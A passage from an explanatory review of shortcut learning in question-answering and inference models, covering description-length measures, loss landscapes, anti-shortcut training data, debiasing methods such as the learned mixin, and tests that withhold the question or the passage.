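If the writer throws away one in ten, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more examples in the same way leaves the share at 52.6% but makes the difference from 50% easier to detect. To avoid false alarms from testing thousands of words, one might require a *z** of 5. A word that occurs 100 times would then need to reach 75% to count as a cue, while one that occurs 10,000 times would need only 52.5%. Large datasets should therefore show many more cues than small ones, even if people write both in the same way.

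In SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, Gardner and colleagues found many words over the threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near". Networks had picked up on them too. When a fine-tuned network was given only a single word as input, words with a high *z** raised the probability of the matching label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low *z** did. With a different network and a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and the networks might treat the same words differently in a sentence.

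Whether to adopt the competency assumption depends on what a test is for. Someone who wants to sort film reviews should let the program use the word "amazing". Gardner and colleagues also accept that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. But the assumption is easy to defend for reading comprehension, because the presence of the word "and" in an option is not an acceptable reason to choose it.

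The same theory suggests how to remove word cues from a dataset by editing its examples. The practical way is to change the correct label in about half of the edits, though this result depends on strong independence assumptions that Gardner and colleagues say human edits can't meet. Edits to a set of yes-or-no questions came close to that proportion, and almost all the word cues disappeared. Edits to a set of film reviews changed the label every time and had no visible effect on the cues.

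### How many bits a shortcut saves

Shinoda and colleagues also measured learnability by description length, as Lovering and colleagues did for grammatical features. They computed it with a method called the online code, which Voita and Titov explain with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives the right answer a probability *p*, sending it takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is 2 bits at 25%, 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%.

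1. Alice sends the answers to a small block of questions as if every possible answer were equally likely.
2. She and Bob each train a network on that block, with the same settings and random seed, so they end up with identical models.
3. Alice uses the model to send the next block more cheaply.
4. Both train again on all the answers sent so far, and so on to the end.

For questions with *K* options, the total cost is

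$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=m+1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_j}$$

where *m* is the number of answers in the first block, *N* is the number of answers in all, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the model trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the right answer to question *j*.

If 400 four-option questions are split into blocks of 100, 100 and 200, Alice's first block always takes 200 bits. If the network learns quickly and gives right answers a probability of 50% in the second block and 90% in the third, those blocks take 100 and 30 bits, for a total of 330. If it is still guessing in the second block and reaches 50% in the third, the total is 600. The two networks might be equally accurate after further training, but the code is longer for the one that needed more examples.

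Voita and Titov show how misleading accuracy can be. A small classifier predicted parts of speech from word vectors with 93.7% accuracy, and it predicted random tags from the same vectors with 96.3% accuracy. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, while the parts of speech took only 173, because the classifier had to memorise the random tags.

Shinoda and colleagues computed the cost for questions on which only one of the shortcuts works. They used 1,400 questions from SQuAD, 4,000 from NaturalQuestions, 3,000 from RACE and 300 from ReClor. The table gives their totals, averaged over five runs, with the bits per question in brackets:

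| Dataset | Shortcut that works | BERT, kilobits | RoBERTa, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Position | 4.65 (3.3) | 4.22 (3.0) |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 (3.5) | 3.73 (2.7) |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 (4.1) | 4.52 (3.2) |
| NaturalQuestions | Position | 6.28 (1.6) | 5.37 (1.3) |
| NaturalQuestions | Word matching | 12.24 (3.1) | 9.08 (2.3) |
| NaturalQuestions | Type matching | 11.76 (2.9) | 8.83 (2.2) |
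| RACE | Telltale word | 0.52 (0.17) | 0.41 (0.14) |
| RACE | Overlap | 4.16 (1.4) | 3.55 (1.2) |
| ReClor | Telltale word | 0.33 (1.1) | 0.28 (0.9) |
| ReClor | Overlap | 0.55 (1.8) | 0.52 (1.7) |

For BERT on NaturalQuestions, the 6.28 kilobits for position are spread over 4,000 questions. That is about 1.6 bits per question, which corresponds to the model giving an answer a probability of 34%. The 3.1 and 2.9 bits per question for word matching and type matching correspond to 12% and 13%. These averages include the early blocks, when the model had seen hardly any questions.

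The figures mostly match the ranking from the behavioural tests, except that RoBERTa on SQuAD needed fewer bits for word matching than for position. Shinoda and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa learning word matching readily on that dataset. They also see this in the behavioural tests, although position still led there. Word matching and type matching also swap ranks between the two extractive datasets, so only position's lead is fairly stable.

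In multiple choice, guessing takes 2 bits per question. With the telltale word, BERT needed only 0.17 bits on RACE, while overlap on ReClor reduced the number of bits by less than 0.2. Comparing RACE with ReClor directly would be misleading, though, because the early questions take the most bits and weigh more in a small set.

These numbers don't fully isolate the shortcuts, because a network can also learn to answer the questions by reading, and each shortcut again has its own set of questions. RoBERTa needed fewer bits than BERT in every row, and Shinoda and colleagues accept that the measure partly reflects a network's general ability. *What they do when in doubt* (2020), a study of networks that turn one sequence into another, describes a more direct way to compare two rules. It trains a network on examples that fit both rules, then measures how many bits it takes to encode the held-out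 answers that each rule would give.

Shinoda's figures rank shortcuts but don't include the skill they replace, which would also be useful to measure. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* gives description lengths in GPT-2, an early language model, for both a false cue and the feature that the model was supposed to use. The cue's description length ranged from about a fifth of the intended feature's to more than five times it, depending on the task.

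### The amount of data can change the preference

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict which feature a network will choose. They split the cost of a rule into a fixed part, for learning the rule, and a part that grows with the number of examples, for the errors and doubts that remain. The network should choose the rule with the lowest total. Suppose a crude rule costs 100 bits to learn and then 1 bit per example, and a better one costs 400 bits and then 0.2. They break even when

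$$100 + N = 400 + 0.2N$$

which gives *N* = 375. With fewer examples the crude rule is cheaper, and with more the better one is.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with a colour cue and a set of small watermarks added. They estimated the costs of each feature separately, calculated where the preference should change, and trained networks on datasets of different sizes. The predicted and observed points of change correlated at 0.976. Around each point, the networks used both features to some extent and shifted gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Shinoda's question-answering networks also seemed to use a mixture.

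In their theory, more data can also make a network less robust. If a complicated false cue predicts the answer better than the real skill does, a network trained on a medium-sized dataset will use the skill, but one trained on a large dataset will use the cue, as happened with the watermarks.

If the theory carries over to text, training on more questions of the same kind would never have stopped Shinoda's networks from relying on shortcuts. Each shortcut always pointed to the right answer in training, so a more complicated rule could do little to improve predictions, and the networks would still prefer the rule that was easiest to learn, however many questions they saw. But text has many partly useful features that overlap, and Marty and colleagues say their theory doesn't yet cover that case.

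### What pictures of the loss can and can't prove

Shinoda and colleagues examined the loss landscape to explain why networks prefer some shortcuts. Every setting of a network's parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and the loss at that point is its height. Training moves the network downhill. A space with 110 million dimensions can't be drawn, so researchers pick two random directions from the trained network and plot how the loss changes along them.

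For each shortcut, Shinoda and colleagues trained a BERT model on questions where only that shortcut worked, and checked that it did best on test questions of the same kind. They then plotted the loss at weights near those of each trained model, using questions where every shortcut works. The models trained on position and on the telltale word tended to lie in deeper and flatter valleys of the loss. Other research has linked flat valleys to good performance on new data, and they offer this as an explanation of why models prefer those two shortcuts.

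The depth of the valley is less informative than it looks, because it mainly measures how well what a network learned carries over. It is the loss when a network trained on one set of questions, such as position-only questions, answers a different set. A valley that is flat along two random directions may also be steep along many others. Finally, the pictures show the loss only near trained networks, while fine-tuning starts from BERT's pre-trained parameters and might never pass near a wide valley elsewhere.

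Scimeca and colleagues, who devised this method, call their pictures a qualitative view, and they also tested the idea. They took a network that used one cue, randomly shifted its parameters, and retrained it on images where all the cues agreed. Networks that had used colour went back to using it even after large shifts. Those that had used shape, size or orientation switched to colour if the shift was large enough. This is more direct evidence that solutions based on colour take up more of the parameter space.

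They also looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 weren't enough for orientation. One of the three kinds of network preferred the cues in this order. Shinoda and colleagues report no such tests for text, so their landscapes are consistent with the preference for position but don't show what causes it.

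### Adding questions that break the shortcut

In the last experiment, Shinoda and colleagues tested how many anti-shortcut examples a training set needs. They kept the set's size fixed and varied the share of anti-shortcut examples, using SQuAD for the extractive shortcuts and RACE for the others. With no anti-shortcut examples, every shortcut showed a clear gap. The gap closed when the share reached about 70% for position, 80% for the telltale word and 90% for overlap. For word matching and type matching, it almost never closed.

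Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the more learnable a shortcut is, the smaller the share of anti-shortcut examples needed for a model to score similarly on shortcut and anti-shortcut examples. They recommend considering learnability when designing remedies. In the Japanese version of their paper, they add that changing the data doesn't seem to be enough for word matching and type matching, which may need a different loss function or network design.

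This result means that SQuAD needs no correction for answer position. About 68% of its training answers already lie outside the first sentence, almost exactly the share at which the scores were equal, and BERT trained on all of SQuAD showed practically no gap between the scores.

Elsewhere, equal scores are harder to interpret, because part of the shortcut gap can come from the anti-shortcut questions being more difficult. If this difference in difficulty adds 10 points to the gap and the scores are still equal, the network's use of the cue must contribute −10 points. The network is then avoiding the cue, and does worse than it should on questions where the cue points to the right answer.

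This may well have happened with overlap. With four options, the one with the most overlap would be right 25% of the time if overlap meant nothing, so a neutral training set has about 75% anti-shortcut examples. At 90%, the option with the most overlap is right only 10% of the time. A network trained on such a set has good reason to avoid that option, and the scores may have met because this new bias cancelled out the greater difficulty of the anti-shortcut questions. (The telltale word has no such simple neutral point, since many questions don't contain it in any option.)

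*d* is also likely to be large for word matching and type matching. Word matching fails when another sentence is worded more like the question, and type matching fails when the passage has at least two candidate answers of the right type. Both conditions make a question harder for people too, so a network that had dropped the shortcut entirely might still show a gap, and closing that gap would be the wrong goal.

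A network can still retain traces of the cue after the gap closes. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that debiasing can even make a cue easier to extract from the network. The network could therefore start using the cue again after further training.

Shinoda's conclusion also seems to conflict with the grammar experiments of Lovering and colleagues, in which models needed more counterexamples to overcome a cue that was easier to extract relative to the real rule. On that basis, position should have needed the largest share of anti-shortcut examples, but it needed the smallest. This could be because the skill that replaces the position shortcut is easier to learn. Answering a question about a later sentence takes no more skill than answering one about the first, whereas a model that can't rely on type matching has to learn to choose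 between rival candidates. If this explanation is right, the share needed depends at least as much on how easy the skill is to learn as on how easy the shortcut is.

Paired questions like those of Lai and colleagues could test this. If the two versions of each question made the same demands on the reader, *d* would be close to zero, and the point where the scores met would be more informative about the shortcut. Their pairs don't quite meet this condition, because the shortcut versions remove the rival candidates or add an easier sentence.

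## Removing a learned cue

A network trained on questions whose answers are in the first sentence may look only there because it could learn nothing else from those questions, or because the cue was easier to learn than reading. Debiasing can help show which explanation is right. If researchers keep the same questions but change the training method, and the network then reads the whole passage, the questions must have contained enough to learn from. The new method adds only the assumption that an answer can be anywhere, which the questions lacked. If the network still doesn't read the whole passage, the result is less informative, because the method may have been too weak.

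### Supplying the cue during training

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) combined the predictions of two models in an ensemble. The bias model predicts from the cue alone, and the main model is the network they want to keep.

1. Build a bias model that gives each possible answer *i* a probability *b<sub>i</sub>* from the cue alone.
2. During training, combine this with the main model's probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and compute the loss from the combined prediction.
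3. Adjust the main model to reduce that loss, and leave the bias model as it is.
4. At test time, drop the bias model and use *p<sub>i</sub>*.

When the cue already makes the right answer likely, the combined loss is small, so training does little to build the cue into the main model. The main model learns mostly what the cue doesn't predict. When the answer is in the first sentence, for example, it learns mostly to choose the right words within that sentence.

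The simplest combination is a product of experts, which multiplies the two probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_i = \text{softmax}(\log p_i + \log b_i)$$

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The learned mixin adds a weight:

$$\hat{p}_i = \text{softmax}(\log p_i + g(X)\log b_i)$$

Here *g(X)* is a positive number that the main model computes from *X*, its internal representation of the question and passage. The bias model's influence can therefore vary from question to question.

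### BERT learns to read from first-sentence questions

Ko and colleagues applied both formulas to BERT, using the 28,263 SQuAD questions with first-sentence answers. Their bias model was a fixed rule that favoured all the words of the first sentence equally. They also tried giving the words random position numbers that kept the original order. These are the F1 scores on SQuAD's development questions:

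| Training of BERT | First-sentence questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Random position numbers | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Product of experts | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| Learned mixin | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |
| Control (random questions) | – | – | 85.06 |

With the learned mixin, BERT scored 79.79 on questions about later sentences, although its training data included no such questions. This recovered 44.2 of the 47.6 points that separated the untreated network from the control, so the biased questions contained nearly all the information BERT needed to answer questions about later sentences.

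Pre-training may explain some of that, but probably not most of it. BiDAF, which learns the task almost from scratch, rose from 27.92 to 62.84 with the learned mixin, while its control scored 70.52.

On first-sentence questions, BERT lost only 0.7 points, while BiDAF lost about 6 and XLNet about 5. When the researchers applied the learned mixin to the full SQuAD training set, BERT's score fell from 88.63 to 88.44.

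### Why the simple product failed

The results of 42.24 and 81.64 differ because the bias model favoured the first sentence to different degrees. Ko and colleagues define log *b<sub>i</sub>* as 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others. Adding 1 to a word's score multiplies its weight by *e*, about 2.7. In the learned mixin, *g(X)* averaged 7.42 during training, which gives a factor of *e*<sup>7.42</sup>, or about 1,670.

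Training lowers the score of each wrong word with a force equal to that word's combined probability. Take an invented passage of 120 words, with 24 in the first sentence, and a network that starts out with no preference. The total downward push on the later words is then:

| Bias model | Factor favouring the first sentence | Push against later words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.80 |
| Product of experts | 2.7 | 0.60 |
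| Learned mixin | 1,670 | 0.002 |

With the simple product, the network still had to learn most of the cue itself to get a low loss, and it kept what it had learned after the bias model was removed. With the learned mixin, lowering the scores of later words barely reduced the loss. Because every answer was in the first sentence, a larger weight on the bias model always reduced the loss, so training tended to increase it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer had found that networks often shrink this weight to zero and suggested a penalty to prevent that, but the penalty made little difference here.

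The result is weaker evidence about the simple product in general than it seems, because the values 1 and 0 are the shares of answers inside and outside the first sentence, not the logarithms of those shares. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so with logarithms even the simple product would have ruled out later sentences completely during training.

Another bias model hardly helped, for the same reason. It used the share of answers that start at each word position, and BERT reached only 38.59 with it, even when trained using the learned mixin. If 5% of answers start at a given position, the factor is *e*<sup>0.05</sup>, about 1.05. A weight of 7.42 would raise the factor only to 1.45.

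These results also support the earlier explanation of why cutting each training passage to its first sentence worked so well. Cutting removes the later words, while the learned mixin keeps them but removes nearly all the pressure to lower their scores. Cutting gave 81.18, shuffling the sentences 81.90 and the learned mixin 81.64. Three such different treatments would be unlikely to give such similar results if much of the position cue were left.

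### Other positions and datasets

The learned mixin also worked when the training answers were all in another sentence, though it helped less when they came later in the passage. It raised BERT's score from 43.14 to 80.36 when the training answers were in the second sentence, but only from 66.69 to 72.30 when they were in the fifth sentence or later. The latter training set was smaller, and its answers were more spread out, which made the cue harder to specify.

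On other datasets, it is less clear whether the biased questions contained enough for a model to learn from. When BERT was trained on NewsQA questions with answers in the first sentence, the learned mixin raised its score from 27.99 to 44.50, far below the 69.94 it reached with the full training set. On NaturalQuestions, the score rose from 56.79 to 72.83, compared with 78.79 for the full set. The smaller number of training questions doesn't fully explain the gap on NewsQA, because Ko and colleagues got 58.22 when they used the learned mixin with an equally large set of questions whose answers were only in later sentences. Either BERT learned less from the questions about first sentences, or it still relied partly on the cue.

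### Learning the bias model by hiding words

Most cues are harder to specify exactly than "the answer is in the first sentence". Yu, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering*, had the network learn the bias model instead. They gave BERT extra branches that received only part of the input. For multiple-choice questions, one branch received the passage and the options but not the question, so it could score well only by using shortcuts. The main branch received the full input, and its loss depended on both branches' predictions. In one version of the method, the main branch alone produces the answer at test time.

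The researchers tested this on three multiple-choice datasets: MCTest (children's stories), DREAM (dialogues) and RACE. They altered each test set in four ways, for example by replacing a wrong option with a sentence copied from the passage. They also tested SQuAD with three kinds of distractor sentence. The table gives the average gain over ordinary training on the altered tests, in points of accuracy or F1:

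| Method | MCTest | DREAM | RACE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 5.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Learned mixin | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Counterfactual variable control | 6.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 6.6 |

The new method produces real but modest gains. On altered MCTest questions that had an option copied from the passage, accuracy rose from 20.2% to 28.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. The SQuAD comparison also gives the new method an advantage, because it had two shortcut branches and the older methods had only one.

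The reason the method works is less clear. Its printed formula multiplies the two branches' probabilities, which gives values between 0 and 1, and then applies softmax to those values. With four options, the combined prediction can never give the right answer a probability above about 48%. Even a question that the shortcut answers perfectly still has a large loss and so continues to train the main branch, unlike in a true product of experts.

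### Cues in ordinary SQuAD

A cue that works on every training question is an extreme case. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) tested debiasing on weaker cues in the ordinary SQuAD training set. It measured a network's reliance on each cue with a conservative version of the shortcut gap.

1. Give each development question a number for the feature in question, such as how many words separate the answer from the nearest question word.
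2. Split the questions into two groups at the threshold that makes the measured gap largest.
3. Draw 800 questions from each group, compute exact match, and repeat this 100 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of each group's scores, and measure the distance between the two ranges. If they overlap, the gap is zero.

They computed the same gap for people by comparing SQuAD's annotators with one another. Between short and long answers, BERT's gap was 12.5 points and people's was 13.6, presumably because it is harder to agree on where a long answer begins and ends. For the distance between the answer and the question's words, BERT's gap was 8.6 points and people's was only 0.3.

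Mikula and colleagues then compared resampling, the learned mixin described above, and confidence regularisation as treatments of BERT. Resampling repeats questions from the smaller group until both groups are equally common. Confidence regularisation first trains an ordinary model, then lowers that model's confidence on questions where a bias model does well, and trains a new model to match the adjusted predictions.

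They treated six features, with a separate network for each. These are the averages:

| Treatment | Gap | Exact match on the harder group | Change in F1 on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 75.1 | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | −0.5 |
| Learned mixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 76.1 | +2.3 |

The learned mixin left the smallest gap, but networks trained with it did worse on both groups of questions. Most of the reduction came from answer length, where the gap fell to 0.9, far below the human level. A network with no gap on answer length is probably not a better reader. Excluding answer length, the average gap is 3.1 for the untreated network, 2.6 with the learned mixin and 2.1 with resampling. Resampling was the only treatment that reduced the gap for every feature.

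The learned mixin may have done so much better in Ko's experiment because the bias model there contained only the cue. Mikula and colleagues trained their bias models on the easier group of questions, and the best one got 59% right. A model that accurate may also have learned some genuine reading skill, which the ensemble would then discourage the main model from learning. There was also less reliance on a cue to remove in Mikula's experiment. The researchers note that a bias model that is nearly always right pushes the main model away from correct answers, and they had to scale down its confidence to prevent this.

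Both more elaborate methods were also sensitive to their settings. The researchers chose the settings using the word-distance feature, and both methods did best on that feature in tests on other datasets. Training took about four times as long as usual.

### Changing the model or the dataset

Replacing BERT with RoBERTa-large helped more than debiasing BERT. Without any debiasing, RoBERTa-large had a word-distance gap of 4.8, while the best debiasing method left BERT with a gap of 6.7. RoBERTa-large also had an exact match of 82.4 on the harder group, compared with BERT's 70.7, and an average F1 of 58.3 on the three other datasets, compared with BERT's 47.9. RoBERTa-large is larger than this BERT model, but its extra pre-training text seems to help on its own, since RoBERTa-base, which is about the same size as BERT, had a gap of 6.6 and an average F1 of 53.2.

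In the distractor experiments, counterfactual variable control raised BERT-base's F1 under AddSent from 49.9 to 56.3, but BERT-large scored higher, at 60.2, with ordinary training. The method added only 2.4 points to BERT-large's score.

Not every newer model had smaller gaps, though. T0, a language model that follows written instructions and was trained without SQuAD questions, had an average gap of 5.1 points across the seven features that Mikula and colleagues measured, compared with 4.0 for BERT.

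Training on a different dataset could narrow or widen the gaps. RoBERTa-large had a word-distance gap of 1.7 on SQuAD when trained on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to fool a model, compared with 4.8 when trained on SQuAD. Its exact match on the harder group was also about two points lower, at 80.1. The version trained on TriviaQA had larger gaps than the SQuAD-trained version on every feature except sentence position, where neither had a gap. The network also learned each of its SQuAD cues from at least one other dataset.

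Out-of-distribution tests are a poor way to judge debiasing, because relying more on a cue can raise the score if the test dataset shares that cue with the training data. When Mikula and colleagues used confidence regularisation against the word-distance cue, F1 on NaturalQuestions rose by 7.5 points, but the gap they were trying to close grew by 1.1.

### Removing one cue can strengthen another

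Training a network not to use one shortcut may make it rely more on another. With the learned mixin, removing the gap for passages with several phrases of the right type widened the word-distance gap by 3.8 points. Averaged over the features, all three methods widened some of the other gaps. Mikula and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so changes of a point or less could be chance, but 3.8 points is nearly half of BERT's original word-distance gap.

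In their SQuAD experiment, Yu and colleagues used one shortcut branch that had no access to the question's nouns and names, and another that had no access to its verbs and adverbs. They tested the network on distractors with a changed verb, such as "Tesla left the city of Chicago in 1880" for a question about where Tesla moved that year.

| Shortcut branches in training | AddSent (F1) | Changed verb (F1) |
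|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 49.9 | 44.6 |
| Both | 56.3 | 51.5 |
| Only the one without nouns | 57.7 | 42.1 |
| Only the one without verbs | 52.6 | 50.8 |

The branch without nouns has to find the answer from the verbs, so it discourages the main branch from relying on verbs alone. Used by itself, it gave the best score on AddSent, which mostly changes nouns and names, so someone who tested only on AddSent would have chosen this version. But it also gave the worst score on changed verbs, 2.5 points below ordinary training. The main branch had apparently learned to rely more on nouns and less on verbs.

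### When nobody knows the cue

All the methods so far require someone to name a cue or at least decide which part of the input to hide. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use a very small network to find training examples where a shortcut is likely to fail. They assume that such a network learns mainly shortcuts, so they look for the examples it gets wrong.

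During training, the main network turns each example into a vector. If the small network got an example *x<sub>i</sub>* right, the method mixes in the vector of a random example *x<sub>j</sub>* that has the same label and that the small network got wrong:

$$z_i = (1-\lambda)f(x_i) + \lambda f(x_j)$$

Here *f* is the part of the network that produces the vectors, and *λ* is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The mixed example keeps its label but contains less of the shortcut.

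The new method raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 75.6% on a natural language inference test designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, while lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions by only 0.3 points. The best of the older methods reached 72.5%, and using it required knowing in advance which examples had the cue. The new method also helped larger networks, including one with three billion parameters.

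These tests cover inference, fact checking, paraphrases, abusive comments and product reviews, but not question answering. The closest task is deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. After the network was moved to news articles, its accuracy on this task was 81.2%, compared with 77.1% for ordinary training. Applying the method to reading comprehension would take some redesign, because the method mixes examples with the same label. In extractive question answering, the label is a position in a passage, and two answers that both start at word 40 have nothing else in common.

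Korakakis and colleagues also used description lengths to measure how easily a classifier could extract the word-overlap cue from the trained networks. Higher numbers mean the cue is easier to extract. Ordinary training gave 2.9, a product of experts 3.9 and confidence regularisation 4.5, which agrees with the earlier report that debiasing can make a cue easier to extract. Interpolated learning gave 2.7, which is too close to 2.9 to show that it removed any of the cue.

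The method needs some training examples where the cue fails, and the first-sentence set has none. The small network would still get some questions wrong, but their answers would also be in the first sentence, so mixing them in would not reduce the model's reliance on position. Ko's ensemble succeeded on that set because the researchers already knew the cue.

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, instead used ten examples from the task they wanted a model to do better on. They estimated how much each neuron, a single unit inside the network, contributed to the model's preferred output. Then they switched off between 5% and 40% of the highest-scoring neurons in one layer at a time and kept the version that got the most examples right.

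Two of their tests are clearly question answering: MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. (The others cover sentiment, inference and choosing plausible causes.) Accuracy rose for all four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | BoolQ before | BoolQ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
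| Llama 2 | 44.9 | 49.7 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Mistral | 60.7 | 62.7 | 86.1 | 87.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 70.2 | 74.6 | 82.0 | 84.4 |

Switching off random neurons didn't help, so the choice of neurons matters. Five different random sets of ten examples gave almost the same result for Llama 3.1 on BoolQ, so ten examples seem to be enough to choose a version reliably in that case.

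Ali and colleagues believe that the removed neurons supported habits specific to one kind of data. Their results don't establish this, because they planted no cue and didn't compare questions where a known shortcut works with questions where it fails. For example, a model that said "yes" too often on BoolQ would improve if pruning merely made "no" more likely. To test the idea directly, researchers could take a network trained on questions whose answers are in the first sentence, prune it using ten questions whose answers are in later sentences, and check whether it starts to find answers there.

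## Shortcuts in ordinary question-answering models and benchmarks

Planting a cue in the training data shows that a network can learn it, but ordinary models may not use the same cues. BERT trained on all of SQuAD, for example, showed no sign of choosing answers only from the first sentence. To find out which cues ordinary models use, researchers first withheld either the question or the passage. A model that still answers correctly can't have used both to get the answer.

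### Tests that withhold the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained existing networks on corrupted copies of several datasets. The passage-only copies paired each passage with a randomly chosen question, and the question-only copies replaced each passage with random text that had the possible answers scattered through it.

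| Dataset | Undamaged | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names (accuracy) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What (accuracy) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (accuracy) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The first three datasets ask the reader to fill in a missing name. Who-did-What offers 3.5 candidates on average, so guessing scores roughly 30%, yet a network that was never given the right question scored 52.2%. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people. The CNN dataset prevents this by replacing names with arbitrary labels, and withholding the question or the passage lowered scores much more there.

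They call SQuAD unusually carefully designed because neither the passage nor the question is much use alone. That rules out shortcuts that use only one of them, but the best-known SQuAD shortcuts use a little of each. Type matching uses the passage and one word of the question, and word matching uses words from both.

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested how well networks could answer questions from twelve datasets when given only the first few words of each question. On SQuAD, where questions average about twelve words, the BiDAF model scored 77.2 F1 with the whole question, 44.6 with four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. Four words can contain much of a question's meaning ("Who built the harbour"), so the 44.6 isn't entirely due to shortcuts.

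They then selected a "hard" subset of questions on which the network scored zero when given only two words and whose answer wasn't in the sentence most like the question. BiDAF's F1 on this subset of SQuAD was 45.2. The drop overstates how much the network relied on shortcuts, because the researchers chose the questions partly by where the network had failed. The questions were also harder to begin with. In a sample that the researchers read, 48% of the valid hard questions needed background knowledge, compared with 23% of the easy ones.

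One result is better evidence that a network ignored the question. The Gated-Attention Reader had already got the hard questions of MCTest, the children's stories with four options, wrong when it saw only two words of each question. When it saw the full question, it got 4.3% of them right, compared with 25% for guessing, apparently because it kept most of its wrong answers. But the network was weak and got only 34.3% right on the whole test.

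### Damaged questions and a cue nobody planted

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned BERT separately on five datasets and then damaged the test questions or passages. The table gives F1 when each model was tested on its own dataset:

| Dataset | Undamaged | First half of question | First word only | Passage sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
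| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 70.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| NaturalQuestions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 64.5 |
| QuAC (questions from dialogues) | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 32.4 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 48.2 |

On NaturalQuestions, a network given only one word of the question reached 68% of the full score. Type matching probably accounts for much of this, since a simple program that returned whichever name, date or place of the right type came first scored 35.9 there and 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0. Some of the score may also come from questions that have no answer, which both datasets include. A network gets full marks for leaving such a question blank, even if it made no use of the one word.

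Shuffling the paragraph lowers performance on SQuAD only slightly, which fits Ko and colleagues' finding that ordinary BERT doesn't depend much on where the answer is. The small drop is weak evidence about whether the model understands the text, since a person could also answer many of these questions from a shuffled paragraph.

In another experiment, Sen and Saffari replaced the answers to 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings from the passage. BERT still scored 32.1 on SQuAD's answerable questions, compared with 78.5 after normal training. Sen and Saffari conclude that a model can answer parts of the test without having learned reading comprehension from correct examples. But the remaining 10% of SQuAD still gave BERT nearly nine thousand correct examples, and it may have learned to read from those, since the random answers had no pattern that could teach it a different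 rule.

Sen and Saffari found a cue that nobody had planted by negating every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and counting only "unanswerable" as right. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 got 97.9% of these right, while the one trained on NewsQA got 24.3%. The SQuAD model may have done this without learning what "not" means, because 85% of the questions containing "n't" in its training data, and 89% of those containing "never", were unanswerable. Sen and Saffari attribute the high score to this bias, which is very plausible. To confirm it, one would test the model on answerable questions that contain "n't", where relying on the cue would give the wrong answer.

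### What success without the question proves

The options in a multiple-choice test can be enough to identify the correct answer without the passage or question. *STARC* (2020) reports that RoBERTa answered 40.0% of RACE questions correctly from the options alone, compared with 25% by chance. This is a flaw in the test, because someone who sees a correct answer can't tell whether it required reading the passage or question.

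A model that can answer some questions from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right from the options alone and 90 when it is given the full input. At least 50 of those 90 are questions it got wrong from the options alone. For the rest, it may have relied on cues in the options, or it may have used the question properly and reached the same answer. We can't tell which from the two scores.

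A question in MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, shows the difference between a shortcut being available and a model using it. The question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The right option, "0", is the only one of the ten without the unit J/K, so a model given only the options could pick it as the odd one out. Gemma 3 27B, which was also given the question, didn't use this shortcut. It calculated the change in the gas as 2.88 J/K, left out the surroundings, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K.

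To check whether a model ignores the question, researchers can keep the answer options the same and change the question so that a different option is correct. A model that uses only the options would give the same answer to both questions.

### Training a model on the options alone

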